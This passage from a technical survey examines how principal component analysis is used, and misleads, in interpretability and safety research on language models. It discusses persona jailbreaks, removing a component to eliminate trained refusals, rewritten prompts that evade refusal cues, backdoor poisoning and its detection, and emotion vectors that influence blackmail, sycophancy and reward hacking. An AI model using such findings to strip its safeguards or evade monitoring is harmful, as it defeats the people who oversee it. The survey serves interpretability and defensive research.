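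| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5 | 66.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9 | 99.7 |

Leaving the first token out of the sample works completely in two models and barely at all in two others. In Gemma-2-2B, the first component's share of the variance falls to 15% once special tokens are left out as well. Even in Llama-3.1-8B, the remedy works only if the input includes the special marker that normally opens a text. Without that marker, the first component still holds 91% of the variance after the first token is removed, presumably because of another token.

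Filtering tokens by vector length is more general but needs a suitable cutoff. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B-Base, dropping the 0.8% of tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length reduced the first component's share from 99.7% to 2.9%. At layer 30, a cutoff of ten times the median reduced it from 75% to 8%, but a cutoff of twenty times removed no tokens. The share also depends on text length, since longer texts contain proportionally fewer first tokens. In Pythia-160M it was 88% with chunks of 128 tokens, 67% with 512 and 33% with 2,049, although the longest chunks also joined several texts.

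These choices probably explain part of an apparent disagreement about which models have a dominant component. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, counted how many components were needed to explain 50% to 95% of the variance at each layer. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the count fell sharply in the middle layers, where very few components explained even 95%, and rose again in the final layers. In Gemma, Llama and OLMo-2, it declined gradually. Yet Delisle and Tan found that the first component in Llama held 97% of the variance. Li and Subramani collected activations only at the words they were studying, which excludes the opening marker. The largest activation value they found was around 30–40 in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

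Despite the collapse, linear probes for English grammatical features such as tense and number stayed at about 90% accuracy or higher throughout the models, so the information was available in directions that contribute little to the total variance. Li and Subramani report weaker steering in the collapsed layers, but they judged steering by whether a probe's prediction changed, not by what the model wrote.

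Rescaling the activations is an alternative to dropping tokens. In the earlier example where one token in 500 has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate, that coordinate accounts for a third of the variance. Scaling each token's vector to length 1 reduces that share to about 0.2%, because the extreme token then counts no more than any other. Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so every coordinate has a variance of 1. But this magnifies coordinates that hardly vary, whether or not they contain anything useful. Whitening divides the scores on each component by their standard deviation, which gives all directions equal variance, so PCA can no longer rank them.

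The dominant component also makes explained variance a misleading measure of how well a method reconstructs activations. If this component has a share s of the variance and a method reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − s) times the unexplained fraction of the total. Delisle and Tan show this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned dictionary. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. When they retrained their GPT-2 SAE from a different random start, 47 of the 50 features whose removal did the most damage did not recur. Removing the first component before training raised the recurrence rate among the top 50 from 5.5% to 73%.

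After this removal, the activations still vary along many dimensions. Across nine models, the next 64 principal components together left between 34% and 74% of the remaining variance unexplained. A plot of two or three components therefore shows a small part of the variation, even after careful filtering.

### Features the network uses equally

Variance can mislead even without massive activations, which researchers can identify and often filter out. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks on artificial tasks where they knew what each feature was for. In the simplest experiment, a four-layer network received 32 binary inputs and had to output two features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining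 inputs were noise.

The trained network computed both features perfectly on new inputs. Lampinen and colleagues then examined its last hidden layer, where the two features play the same role because each output is a weighted sum of that layer's activations. They measured each feature's share of the variance by predicting the activations from the feature's value. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for around 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the points form two clusters that match the two values of the easy feature. Each cluster mixes both values of the hard feature, which shows up only in later components, so someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network computes just the easy feature.

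A network can still use a signal with small variance, because later layers can multiply it by a large weight. PCA measures the signal's variance but doesn't account for that weight.

Part of the gap in variance comes from the order in which the network learned the features. It learned the easy feature almost immediately, and the variance along that feature kept growing long afterwards, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first and added the easy one later, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had more variance.

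The rest has to do with the number of ways to compute a non-linear feature. A network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is true" as "X or Y, but not both", or as "X without Y, or Y without X". The two routes produce different intermediate results, and no linear transformation turns one set into the other. A large network can mix several routes, which spreads the variance due to the non-linear feature over many dimensions, and only some of that variance lines up with the final answer. By contrast, all the simple ways of encoding a linear feature are equivalent up to a linear transformation.

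To test this, Lampinen and colleagues gave each of the 16 possible patterns of the four hard inputs its own label and measured how much variance the labels explained together. Any function of those inputs is linear in the labels, so this measure includes the variance from every such function the network computes. If the network had learned both features at the same time, a large gap in variance remained between them. If it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature had slightly more variance. Closing the gap therefore required both learning the hard feature first and measuring it with these labels. But an analyst can only construct the labels by knowing in advance which inputs are relevant, and PCA users looking for unknown features don't know that.

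Features that were more common in the training data, or that a transformer had to output earlier in a sequence, also tended to get more variance. The pattern held across several architectures and training methods, although some combinations weakened or reversed it. These experiments mostly involve small networks and artificial tasks, so the figures of 50% and 5% are weak evidence of the size of the gap in a large language model. But the experiments show that a feature with ten times the variance isn't necessarily more important to the network. If deception depends on a combination of conditions (what the model represents as true, what it is about to write, who is asking), it is more like the hard feature than the easy one.

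Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme case. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, so the visible patterns need not have any obvious relation to the calculation. This shows that what a system computes does not strictly limit what its internal states look like, though nobody suggests that ordinary training produces anything like homomorphic encryption.

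### Components that fail on new inputs

One practical test is to keep only the leading components and check whether the model behaves the same way. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) applied this test to transformers trained on nested brackets and on code completion. The study simplified the models' internal vectors by projecting them onto a few leading components or by grouping them into clusters. The simplified models could match the originals closely on inputs like the training data, but much less closely on inputs that differed systematically, such as more deeply nested brackets. A good match on familiar data was therefore weak evidence that the discarded directions were unimportant.

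The formula p(1 − p)M² shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature has strength 10 when it is present, and every direction in the data has a background variance of 1. If the feature is present in one token in 10,000, it adds only 0.01 to the variance along its direction. PCA in 4,096 dimensions would need about 41 million independent activations to find it, according to the detection threshold of the spiked model. If the researcher assembles prompts so that half of them contain the feature, the feature adds 25 to the variance, and PCA would find it from a small sample.

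Massive activations are also uncommon, but they are large enough to dominate the largest components anyway. In three models that Delisle and Tan measured, 1–3% of tokens had the unusually long vectors that massive activations produce. A feature that matters for safety may be rare in ordinary text without being unusually large, in which case its rank among the components mostly reflects how often it appears in the sample. So a component's absence from the top ranks on ordinary prompts is not evidence about how the model will behave under attack or in an unfamiliar situation.

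### Structure with no trace in the covariance

All the features so far leave some trace in the covariance matrix. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyse data in which one of two hidden factors leaves none. In this "spiked cumulant" model, each sample is

x = λu + S(νv + z),

where u and v are fixed directions at right angles, z is noise with variance 1 in every direction, and λ and ν are random numbers with mean zero. The matrix S shrinks the data along v until the variance there is also 1.

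In the paper's main example, λ is Gaussian with variance 1, while ν is √2 if |λ| is above about 0.67 and −√2 otherwise. So λ determines ν, but the two are uncorrelated because λ and −λ give the same ν. The covariance matrix is I + uuᵀ, which does not include v. PCA can therefore find u once there are more samples than dimensions, but it cannot find v however much data it has. The samples still fall into two overlapping groups along v, centred at about −0.82 and 0.82.

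A very small neural network can detect v. An autoencoder with one hidden unit computes a score s = w·x and reconstructs the sample as w σ(s), where σ is a fixed function. If σ(s) = s, minimising the average squared error gives the first principal component. Now let σ be the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and let w have length 1. The average errors are

linear: E‖x‖² − E[s²]

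ReLU: E‖x‖² − E[max(s, 0)²].

The linear error depends only on the variance of the scores. The ReLU error depends only on the positive scores, so for a given variance it falls if the scores have a longer positive tail. Tilting w from u towards v lengthens that tail, because the samples with the most extreme λ all have a positive ν. A small tilt b reduces the variance in proportion to b² but lengthens the tail in proportion to b, so some tilt always lowers the ReLU error. The trained w therefore correlates with both u and v, but a single vector can't separate them.

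Since max(s, 0)² is never larger than s², the ReLU autoencoder reconstructs the data less accurately than PCA. Conde Mendes and colleagues show that the same holds for any choice of σ. When they labelled new samples by which side of v each sample fell on, PCA's direction classified them no better than chance, while the directions from suitable non-linear autoencoders did much better. Choosing the method with the lowest reconstruction error would therefore favour PCA here, even though it misses v.

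The non-linear methods needed more samples than PCA to find u, and σ has to suit the kind of dependence. In the example above, tanh fails because its symmetry cancels the relevant term. If ν is related to λ³ instead, tanh succeeds and ReLU fails. The exact cancellation in the covariance is contrived. Conde Mendes and colleagues prove that structure of this kind can exist and that simple networks can learn it, but they don't measure how common it is in language models.

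In an older, more concrete case, a method that looks beyond the covariance found more than PCA. Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for directions along which the scores are statistically independent, which usually means far from Gaussian, and these directions need not be at right angles. In *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on 28 artificial edge detectors whose responses depend on the frequency, angle and phase of a pattern. ICA found all three properties, and PCA missed the angle. In the first layer of the image network InceptionV1, ICA with 16 components found all seven properties they expected, and PCA missed two. They identified the properties by looking at generated images, so they may have seen what they hoped to see. They suggest that PCA missed properties because its components have to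 be at right angles.

### Superposition

Orthogonality is a serious restriction if models store more features than they have dimensions. The smallest example of superposition is three features in a plane, with directions 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), w₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2).

If the three features' strengths are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the covariance matrix is w₁w₁ᵀ + w₂w₂ᵀ + w₃w₃ᵀ, which has 3/2 in both diagonal entries and zero elsewhere. The variance is therefore 3/2 in every direction of the plane, so PCA cannot distinguish the features' directions from any others.

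Unequal variances, such as 1.2, 1 and 0.8, give the components definite directions, but neither component matches a feature. The first lies 15° from w₁. The second must be perpendicular to the first, so it lies 45° from the line through w₂ and 15° from the line through w₃. In any case, two components could not represent three features separately.

The features would still be easy to find if only one were active at a time, with a positive strength. The points would then lie on three rays from the origin, visible in a scatter plot. The covariance matrix loses this information because it contains only averages of products of pairs of coordinates. SAEs are designed to exploit sparsity (few features being active at once), and their dictionaries can contain more directions than the space has dimensions.

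Delisle and Tan compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with PCA. Their standard SAEs, using 64 dictionary features per token, left 12–32% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. PCA left 21–64% unexplained, even when they picked the best 64 components separately for each token. Superposition predicts this result, but the comparison isn't a clean test because the SAEs had four times as many directions available as PCA, and having more directions helps with many kinds of data. The SAEs also left a substantial share of the variance unexplained, so a sparse sum of directions may not fully describe the activations either.

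### The neuron basis

Researchers turned to SAEs partly because they believed that individual neurons respond to unrelated things. A neuron here is one coordinate of a feed-forward block's hidden layer, where the network applies a non-linear function to each coordinate separately. Work from 2026 challenges that belief. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE features, and used them to trace which parts of a model produce a given behaviour. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activations count separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports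 that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If this is right, PCA on a feed-forward layer can make the data harder to interpret. The network's non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the original coordinates a special status. PCA ignores that status, since rotating all the activations just rotates the components with them. Suppose two neurons each have one role, and they have equal variance and a correlation of just 0.05. The principal components are then their sum and their difference, so each component mixes the two roles equally.

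There is less reason to expect single coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful, apart from the few that contain massive activations, because the network doesn't apply a separate non-linear function to each one. Each neuron in a feed-forward block adds to the stream along its own output direction, but a block typically has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so those directions cannot all be at right angles. Even if the neurons are clean, there can therefore be superposition in the residual stream, where most of the safety studies apply PCA.

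Directions would still be useful even if each neuron responded to only one feature. Hundreds of neurons might respond to the same feature, and a broad property such as "the user is asking for something harmful" could depend on all of them. If those neurons vary together, a component that sums them would be more useful than any one of them. Examining neurons instead of components also doesn't remove the bias towards easy features. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, most units responded to the easy feature, and even the units that encoded the hard feature usually had more of their variance explained by the easy one. A researcher who labels each neuron by what it responds to most strongly could therefore miss the hard feature, as PCA does.

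## Which safety-relevant directions has PCA found?

PCA has helped researchers find directions for honesty, persona, emotion and refusal in language models, and for poisoned examples in the training data of image classifiers. Some of these directions are only known to track a property, while altering activations along others changes the model's behaviour. In several cases, researchers used PCA to discover a pattern but ran their main causal experiments with a related direction, usually a difference in means.

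### Honesty and other concepts

Zou and colleagues use the first principal component of the differences between paired activations as a reading vector. They call this method linear artificial tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain scanning. To study a concept such as truthfulness, the researcher asks the model to consider how truthful a statement is and ends the prompt just before the model would answer. To study a behaviour such as lying, the researcher gives the model the same task under two contrasting instructions. By default, LAT uses activations from the last token of the prompt for concepts and from every token of the response for behaviours.

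Subtraction isolates the property better when the task and response are the same under both instructions, because it cancels most of what the instructions don't affect. For concepts, the two activations come from different statements, so subtraction helps only if the statements are otherwise alike. If the researcher paired statements at random, the covariance matrix of the differences would be twice that of the activations, and PCA would return the same components as without pairing. Only the prompt and the choice of statements would then make PCA more likely to find the intended concept.

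Zou and colleagues describe the method as unsupervised, but they used a few labelled examples (25 exam questions in one truthfulness experiment) to choose the sign of the direction and the best layer. They extracted truthfulness directions from Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using three different sets of examples. The average accuracies on a test of common misconceptions were within four points of each other, and well above what the models achieved under standard scoring. This is good evidence that the directions track something more general than the quirks of one dataset.

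Zou and colleagues judge a reading vector by what it predicts and what it changes, not by how much variance it explains. They also steered models with reading vectors, but a reading vector shifts the activations in the same direction for every input, and they found a "contrast vector" much more effective. They compute a contrast vector by running the current input under two opposing prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. This doesn't involve PCA, so their strongest evidence of control is not evidence about the principal component.

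### The Assistant Axis

To find the main ways a model's character can vary, Lu and colleagues ran PCA on the averaged activations of three models playing 275 characters. The first 4 components explained 70% of the variance in Gemma 2 27B, while Qwen 3 32B needed 8 and Llama 3.3 70B needed 19. The first component runs from fantastical characters, such as a bard, ghost or leviathan, to characters such as an evaluator, reviewer or consultant.

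To compare models, Lu and colleagues measured how closely each character's vector aligned with a component and correlated these values between models. For the first component, every correlation was above 0.92. For the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 for pairs that included Gemma. Gemma's third component was almost unrelated to those of the other two models. The three models received the same characters and questions, so some of the agreement could come from these shared inputs. However, the first component had a similar meaning when the researchers replaced the characters with 240 personality traits, separating traits such as "calm" and "methodical" from traits such as "flippant" and "bitter".

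The best evidence for the interpretation comes from activations that Lu and colleagues collected separately, while each model answered as its usual Assistant. On a scale with the most extreme characters at 0 and 1, the Assistant was within 0.03 of one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of the next nine. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the Assistant's mean activation minus the mean of the vectors for fully played characters. This axis is not a principal component, but its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 at every layer.

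Most of the causal experiments use the Assistant Axis. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to adopt other identities, and stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Lu and colleagues also tested persona-based jailbreaks, which try to bypass a model's safety training by giving it a character likely to comply. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful responses 65–89% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant reduced that rate significantly, usually because the model redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing outright.

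Constant steering changes every response, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the model has moved too far from the Assistant. If h is the activation, v the unit vector along the axis and τ the chosen minimum, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

When the score h·v is above τ, the second term is zero, so h doesn't change. When it is below τ, the rule adds just enough of v to bring the score up to τ. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of scores from 912,000 responses and applied the rule to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful responses to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%, with no loss of performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They chose these settings using the same jailbreaks and tests, so the results are probably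 somewhat better than they would be on new ones. But capping also helped in separate case studies, including conversations where an uncapped model had reinforced a user's delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts.

The axis is less useful as a detector of harm, because it measures departure from the model's usual character and many departures are harmless. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding tasks but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. A model's score on the axis while playing a character correlated at 0.39–0.52 with how often it then answered harmful questions, which leaves at least 73% of the variation in harmful answers unexplained. For example, "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the Assistant, but models give more harmful responses as the demon.

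Lu and colleagues repeated the main experiments with the first principal component. Steering along it had similar effects, and it also detected drift, but capping along it was less effective against jailbreaks in both models. In the earlier Llama 3.1 70B, the first component didn't clearly separate Assistant-like characters from the rest. Lu and colleagues therefore recommend using the difference in means for other models. PCA showed that the Assistant lies at one end of the main variation among characters, but the first component may not have this meaning in other models.

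### Emotion concepts

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used PCA in two ways on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, and subtracted the mean across emotions. This gave one vector per emotion, but these also responded to things unrelated to emotion.

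To remove some of this unwanted variation, they ran PCA on activations from emotionally neutral text. They took the leading components that together explained 50% of the variance and removed them from the emotion vectors. They reasoned that directions along which neutral text varies strongly are unlikely to be specific to emotion. Removing the components made the scores less noisy from token to token, though the main findings held without this step.

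The method could remove too much or too little. A direction that varies in neutral text may also carry part of the emotional signal, which the projection would then remove. In a model where massive activations give one component most of the variance, the 50% rule would remove only that component and leave every other source of unwanted variation.

Sofroniew and colleagues then ran PCA on the 171 cleaned vectors. The first component explained 26% of the variance and ranged from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explained 15% and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. If the vectors were spread evenly in all directions, each component would explain only about 0.6%. For the 45 emotions with matching human ratings, the first component correlated at 0.81 with valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and the second at 0.66 with arousal (how intense it is). Sofroniew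 and colleagues don't find this surprising, since they expect even a simple text-embedding model to show similar structure.

In their causal experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model with the vectors for individual emotions, but not with the valence component or any other component. In one experiment, the model chose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and its choices gave each activity an Elo rating, as used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, a vector's steering effect correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's score had predicted the model's preferences before steering. The researchers also report that emotion vectors influence rates of blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting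 flaws in how a task is scored).

Two other models have a similar valence component, but the arousal component is less consistent. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur et al., 2026) repeated the analysis on Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B with nine stories per emotion. At the best layer, the first component correlated with valence at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma. The second component's correlation with arousal reached 0.41–0.45 with stories written by Gemma but no more than 0.21 with stories written by Apertus. Choosing the best of 30 or 40 layers inflates these correlations somewhat.

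The first component tracks valence only in some layers. In Apertus, the correlation between the two was near zero in the first half of the layers and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high in early layers and collapsed around layer 18, even though the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed similar. Valence may have moved to a later component as the variances changed. A monitor that used the first component at every layer would then measure different things at different depths.

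*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends the comparison to models that process images as well as text. Across 21 combinations of model and data source, the first component's median correlation with human valence ratings was 0.90 (range 0.47 to 0.98). Correlations with at least one set of human ratings exceeded 0.8 in 14 of the 21 cases for valence but in only four for arousal. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because each analysis used only six emotions. The first two components explained more than half of the variance in every case, but six points can vary along at most five directions, so two components would explain 40% even if the points were evenly spread.

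### What safety training changes

Researchers can also decompose the change that training makes to a model. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to refuse jailbreaks. The training reduced the average harmfulness of its responses to jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each layer, they compared activations from the same prompts before and after training and fitted the linear map that best predicted one from the other:

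x_after ≈ W x_before + b.

If training changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I and b would be zero. Pan and colleagues therefore applied singular value decomposition to W − I. This gives orthogonal directions in the original model's activation space, ranked by how far training moves an activation per unit along each direction.

The ranking differs from PCA's because it doesn't depend on how much the activations vary along each direction. Pan and colleagues measure explained variance with squared singular values, which give the true share of variance in the shift only if the original activations vary equally along all directions. Any change that is the same for every prompt goes into b and doesn't appear in the components.

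By this measure, one component was enough to reach every threshold tested in the first ten layers of the model trained on example refusals. The number of components needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. In the model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, the number kept rising through the last layer. The number of components needed to describe what safety training changed therefore depends on the layer and the training method.

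In later layers, the dominant component predicted refusals with high accuracy, as did a direction obtained from labelled examples. Some smaller components also had recognisable roles. At layer 14, one responded to words that set up a hypothetical or fictional scenario. Another responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-playing jailbreaks. Pan and colleagues identified these roles by tracing each component back to the input tokens that contributed most to it, and illustrated them with a prompt they wrote.

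The interventions are stronger evidence. Removing the dominant component at layer 25 eliminated the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Removing one of the smaller components at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing one family of jailbreaks, but it still refused the others. Such a specific effect is hard to explain as general damage to the model. Suppressing most of the smaller components also reduced refusals, even with the dominant component intact.

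The smaller components also suggest a weakness in the training. Pan and colleagues rewrote harmful prompts to avoid the surface cues that trigger refusal. Even after the model had trained on 160 examples of each type of attack, these prompts succeeded 30% of the time, while every other type succeeded at most 5% of the time. The model had apparently learned to recognise the style of known jailbreaks as well as the harm in the request. The components describe only what this round of training changed, so if a model could already recognise toxic content, that ability might not appear among them.

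In *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used PCA to study the refusal of harmless requests, a side effect of safety training. They trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B on data with different shares of safety examples and ran PCA on last-token activations pooled across all layers. They compared each version's third component with that of a version trained without safety data. They chose the third component because they estimated the activations had about three intrinsic dimensions.

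| Safety examples in training data | Cosine with original third component | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.91 | 79% |
| 40% | 0.85 | 84% |
| 100% | 0.75 | 97% |

The cosine and the false-refusal rate correlate at −0.94 across all eleven mixtures. But the share of safety data drives both, so the correlation doesn't show that the change in the component causes refusals. The third component could also have mixed with a neighbour of similar variance. Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence by adding a training penalty for concentrating variance in a few components of the middle layers. The penalty reduced false refusals by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. This is evidence that the overall spread of variance affects false refusals, but not that the third component in particular does.

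### Poisoned training data

An older use of PCA is to look for training examples that an attacker has planted. In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker adds training images that have a small mark and a false label, so that the trained network gives that label to any image with the mark. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Brandon Tran, Jerry Li and Aleksander Madry, 2018) showed that the planted images can leave a trace in the network's activations.

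Tran, Li and Madry's defence trains a network on the suspect data and runs PCA separately on the activations for each label. It scores each image by its squared projection onto the first component, removes the images with the highest scores and trains a new network on the rest. In experiments on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, this usually removed most or all of the poisoned images. The backdoor then worked little better on the retrained network than on one trained on clean data. They used the direction to choose which images to remove, and did not steer the network along it.

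They also proved when the method works. Suppose a fraction ε of the images with a given label are poisoned, and neither the clean nor the poisoned activations have a variance above σ² in any direction. Let Δ be the difference between the two groups' means. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some threshold on the size of the score separates the groups, with less than a fraction ε of each on the wrong side.

The condition works because the difference between the groups adds ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² to the variance along Δ. If 5% of the images are poisoned, the means must be about 11σ apart, which adds 5.7σ² to the variance. No other source of variance exceeds σ², so the first component must have a cosine of at least 0.91 with Δ. If only 0.1% are poisoned, the means must be 77σ apart. A defender can't check the condition directly, because measuring Δ requires knowing which images are poisoned.

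Later work improved the method and exposed its limits. In 2021 Jonathan Hayase and colleagues presented SPECTRE, which estimates the covariance of the clean data in a way that outliers can't easily distort, then rescales the activations so that ordinary variation no longer hides the poisoned examples. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues designed attacks that keep poisoned and clean activations close together, which undermines defences that rely on separation. That year, Alaa Khaddaj and colleagues argued that without assumptions about the data, a backdoor can't be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature. The guarantee therefore depends on a condition that an attacker can try to violate.

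### Where the contrast comes from

In most of these cases, the researchers had built the relevant contrast into the data before they ran PCA or a similar decomposition.

| Work | Contrast in the data | Causal test of the component itself |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Prompts that differ in the concept or instruction | Steering worked, but differences computed for each input worked better |
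| Lu and colleagues | Different characters answering the same questions | Steering worked; capping was weaker than with the difference in means |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Stories about different emotions | None; steering used individual emotion vectors |
| Pan and colleagues | The same prompts before and after safety training | Removing the dominant component eliminated refusals |
| Tran, Li and Madry | Clean and poisoned images with the same label | None; the defence removed images |

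Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that the contrast with the original model matters. They also extracted components from the trained model's activations alone, and even the best of these failed to predict refusals. They used the same trained model in both analyses and changed only the matrix they decomposed.

These studies differ in how much the researchers specified in advance. Zou and colleagues chose honesty as the concept and wrote prompts to isolate it, so PCA only had to summarise the difference. Lu and colleagues chose the characters but didn't specify that the main axis should run towards the Assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues chose the emotions but didn't specify valence. PCA found both patterns within the examples they had chosen. Pan and colleagues specified refusal through their training data, but not the smaller components that responded to particular styles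 of jailbreak.

Detecting poisoned images comes closest to finding a direction without a built-in contrast, because the defender doesn't know which images are poisoned or what mark they carry. It works when the poison shifts activations far enough to make up for how few images are poisoned. An unknown safety problem in a language model would have to meet a similar condition to stand out in ordinary activations.

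### Does safety occupy a subspace of its own?

If safety had its own subspace, developers could protect it during later training or filter harmful changes out of it. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a subspace exists in five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each weight matrix, they first decomposed the change between the base model and its aligned version and kept the leading directions. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics problems, harmful examples or a mixture, and measured how much of the new change fell within those directions.

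Harmful training and mathematics training had about the same share of their weight changes along the leading directions, and these shares were no larger than in a random subspace of the same size. This suggests that the leading directions are not specific to safety. They had a stronger effect on behaviour, but for both useful and harmful training. The figures below are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a mixture with 20% harmful data. The two middle rows keep only the part of the weight change within a subspace that has 75% of the available directions.

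| Change applied to the weights | Mathematics accuracy | Harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 1.55 |
| Part within leading alignment directions | 0.57 | 1.91 |
| Part within a random subspace | 0.52 | 1.74 |
| Full change | 0.60 | 2.16 |

Filtering out the leading directions didn't help either. It reduced mathematics accuracy faster than filtering out random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. When Ponkshe and colleagues compared the leading subspaces of the weight changes, those from useful and harmful training overlapped more with each other than the harmful one did with the one from alignment training. These results are strong evidence against defences that filter weight changes through such subspaces, at least in models of this size.

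They then compared activations from 5,000 mathematics problems with activations from two sets of 5,000 harmful or toxic prompts. For each set, they found the leading directions that accounted for a chosen share of the total squared activation. They measured overlap by adding the squared cosines between the two sets of directions and dividing by the number of directions in the smaller set. The result is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one subspace contains the other. The mathematics and harmful subspaces overlapped more than chance would predict, and in some models they overlapped more than the two harmful subspaces did.

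The activation result supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests. High overlap shows that harmful and harmless prompts share many of their leading directions, so removing a whole leading subspace would probably damage ordinary abilities. It doesn't rule out a single direction that separates the two groups. Suppose their activations have identical covariance matrices, and their means lie five standard deviations from zero along one direction, on opposite sides. The measure uses squared activations, which don't depend on sign, so both groups would have the same leading directions and an overlap of 1. A linear probe or a difference in means would still separate them almost perfectly.

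The result is compatible with what Pan and colleagues found, because they removed individual directions from activations, whereas the weight experiments used subspaces with 1% to 99% of the available directions. For a matrix with 2,000 directions, even the smallest of these subspaces has 20.

### Danger or register?

A direction that predicts refusal may reflect how a request is phrased. An informal experiment tested this on nine language models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters. The experimenter took the first principal component of the activation differences between 15 pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course". This direction ranked harmful requests in almost the same order in all nine models, including base models that rarely refuse anything, so whatever it measured was probably present before safety training.

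The experimenter then scored 80 sentences that varied in both content (dangerous or safe) and register (instruction or statement). One set of four contained an instruction to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same instruction for a candle, and a factual statement about each. Partial eta-squared, which measures how much of the variation in scores a factor explains after setting aside the other factors, averaged 0.64 for register and 0.08 for content. The direction therefore mainly separated instructions from statements and did much less to separate dangerous topics from safe ones.

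The comparison somewhat favours register, because the harmful and harmless versions differ by only a word or two, while an instruction and a statement differ in most of their words. Since the experimenter averaged activations over all tokens, even a random direction might separate register better than content. Scores along random directions would show how much of the gap comes from the sentences themselves.

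A follow-up tried to isolate danger by taking the first principal component of the differences between harmful and harmless instructions. This component still reflected register far more than content (0.61 against 0.006). But the differences were all taken in the same direction, from harmless to harmful. If the PCA subtracted their mean, it removed the shift the pairs shared, which is the part most likely to represent danger. The result therefore doesn't show that models lack a linear representation of danger.

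The experiment still shows a problem with many safety tests. They phrase all their harmful requests as instructions, so a direction that responds to instructions can appear to detect harm. Testing the direction on harmless instructions and harmful statements would reveal the mistake.

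## Does PCA do as well as methods that use labels?

When researchers build a dataset around a contrast, they usually know which side each example is on. A difference in means uses these labels, while PCA on randomly signed differences discards them. In most direct comparisons, the difference in means steers better, by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than twenty. Much of that variation probably comes from how each study ran PCA.

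### When PCA agrees with the difference in means

With random signs, as described earlier, the shift δ that all the paired differences share counts as variance. If R is the covariance matrix of the remaining noise in those differences, the variance along a unit vector w is

(δ·w)² + wᵀRw.

If the noise is isotropic, the second term is the same for every w, and the first term is largest when w points along δ. With enough pairs, PCA then returns the same direction as the difference in means.

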